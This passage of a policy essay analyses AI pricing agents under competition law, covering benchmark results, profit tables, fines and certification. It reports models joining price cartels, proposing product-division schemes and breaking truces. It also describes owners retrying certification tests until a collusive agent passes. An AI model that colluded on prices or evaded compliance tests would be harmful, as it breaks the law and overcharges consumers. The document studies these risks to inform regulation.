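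*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers competition law with an agent that helps a dominant supermarket set prices, but it applies no profit pressure. Across six areas of law, the seven models acted lawfully between 38.1 and 55.3 percent of the time. Adding the text of the law to the prompt made a negligible difference for the one model tested that way. These figures probably overstate how often pricing agents break the law, because the scoring treats frequent tracking of competitors' prices as collusion, whereas Article 101 allows a firm to watch its rivals and adapt to them.

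When breaking a rule costs money, complying can be more profitable. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run a simulated import business that pays substantial fines if it sells in a market without the required approvals. Successful models invested carefully and protected their margins, while the weaker ones' failings included compliance violations. Becker would have expected this, since an agent that is good at maximizing profit avoids unprofitable offences, but the result is not evidence that the same agent would avoid a profitable one.

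Claude Opus 5 behaved more like the sceptic's agent in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model identified price fixing as a possible Sherman Act violation but later proposed similar coordination, through price floors or a division of products between sellers. Dividing up products is also illegal between competitors, but a constraint that mentioned only prices would not have covered it. Opus 5 then broke 11 of its truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Kimi broke one.

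The tests show that step 1 is too strong for language models, since some of them give up a target to keep a rule. How often they do so varies so much with the model and the placement of the rule that a regulator could not assume compliance. The tests also measure breaches of stated rules, not tacit collusion, which is harder to define and which no rule yet prohibits.

### Constraints that the developer controls

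The best available answer to step 4 is for the developer to train the constraint into a language model and run the model on its own computers. The owner of a pricing agent then cannot remove the constraint by editing a prompt. The developer also has less to gain than the owner from removing it, because it sells the same model to thousands of businesses and earns almost nothing extra when one of them overcharges.

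So far, the answer has varied between models, so an owner who upgrades can get a less restrained agent without asking for one. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models had. A month later, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5, from the same developer, had returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely given up. For instance, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

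An owner who wants a less restrained agent can also choose a different model. Li and colleagues measured violation rates from zero to more than 60 percent across models then on the market. If a model's weights are downloadable, its owner can train the restraint out of it. A constraint set by the developer therefore works mainly for owners who have no strong wish to escape it.

The models' rankings are weak evidence of how restraint alone affects performance, because the models differ in many ways besides pricing. Andon Labs summed up Opus 4.8 as better aligned but worse at the game, which suggests that restraint hurts performance. In later rounds, however, Fable 5 lost despite its cartels and GPT-6 Sol came first without any.

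### Whether a firm loses by complying alone

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* warns that firms that refrain from using powerful agents may be at a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible for a firm that gives up the software entirely, since it also loses the better demand forecasts. But a firm that keeps the software and makes it follow the best-response rule still has those forecasts.

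The table below shows how large the difference is in the standard market with 100 customers. A firm that "complies" follows the best-response rule, and a firm that "plans ahead" also considers how its rival will react. Each cell lists the firm's profit per period first.

| | Rival complies | Rival plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 22.3, 22.3 | 29.5, 23.7 |
| **Firm plans ahead** | 23.7, 29.5 | up to 33.75 each |

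When only one firm complies, it earns more than its rival and more than it would under full competition, as the fast retailer does against a slow one in Brown and MacKay's model. Keppo and colleagues saw the same ordering of profits when they paired a short-sighted language-model agent with a patient one.

The complying firm loses its share of the collusive profit. It gives up about 4.2 per period if the two agents would otherwise have charged the joint-monopoly price, and about 2.7 if they would have settled at a price of 1.775, as Q-learners tend to. If they would have settled at about 1.67 or below, the firm earns at least as much by complying.

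This lowers the fine needed to deter a single owner. The fine of 114.5 removes the gain from both firms colluding rather than competing. If the owner's rival will keep planning ahead whatever happens, a fine of about 42 is enough at a 10 percent chance of detection.

Without a fine, planning ahead still earns more in both columns, though the advantage over a complying rival is only 1.4 per period. Step 4 therefore still holds, but the owner's temptation in this market is smaller than the full collusive gain suggests. A rival could increase that temptation by pricing below the competitive level to punish a firm that complies, but this would cost the rival money too.

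### What vendors compete on

The position paper on certification argues that AI vendors will compete on how quickly and effectively their agents find collusive prices, rather than on compliance, because firms want technology that raises profits. It concludes that competition between vendors will not protect buyers. The paper offers no evidence about actual vendors, but the reasoning fits a company that sells only pricing software. Such a company's clients can see their own profits but are not shown a price index. If the company serves several sellers in the same market, it also gains when they avoid undercutting each other.

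Liability changes this where the law is clear. The CMA warns pricing consultants that it could hold them to account for giving rival firms recommendations based on each other's confidential information. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* describes a CMA investigation, announced on 2 March 2026, into suspected information sharing between the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott. The CMA is also investigating CoStar, which runs the data tool they used. Paul, Weiss advises businesses that the risk is lower if a vendor keeps each client's data separate. A vendor can advertise this separation, and a client's lawyers can check it.

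Clients' lawyers have no comparable reason to ask whether the software colludes tacitly. Vendors therefore probably compete on compliance in how they handle confidential data, but on profit in how their agents react to public prices. Some general-purpose developers may behave better, because pricing is a small part of their business and an embarrassing test result can hurt the rest.

### Why certification needs limits on retesting

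Mandatory certification would give vendors and owners a reason to care about compliance. The position paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among humans only because they find it difficult and it is hard to prove, and that neither reason applies to AI agents.

Certification makes deterrence easier by replacing an offence that is hard to detect with one that is easy to detect, since an inspector who cannot tell whether two firms are colluding can still check whether their agents have certificates. If inspections catch half of all uncertified agents in any period, a fine of just over 22.9 is enough to remove the gain of 11.45. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 114.5.

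The owner's incentive then shifts from avoiding the law to passing the test. Suppose the test fails 95 percent of collusive agents. An owner who submits 20 collusive agents, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. An owner who does not know that any of the agents is collusive can get the same result by trying many and keeping the most profitable one that passes.

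A regulator could limit this by recording every submission, charging for each attempt and raising the pass mark after a failure. It would also have to monitor the agent after certification, because the owner can still overstate costs to make a high price look competitive, or let the agent charge the highest price a cap allows.
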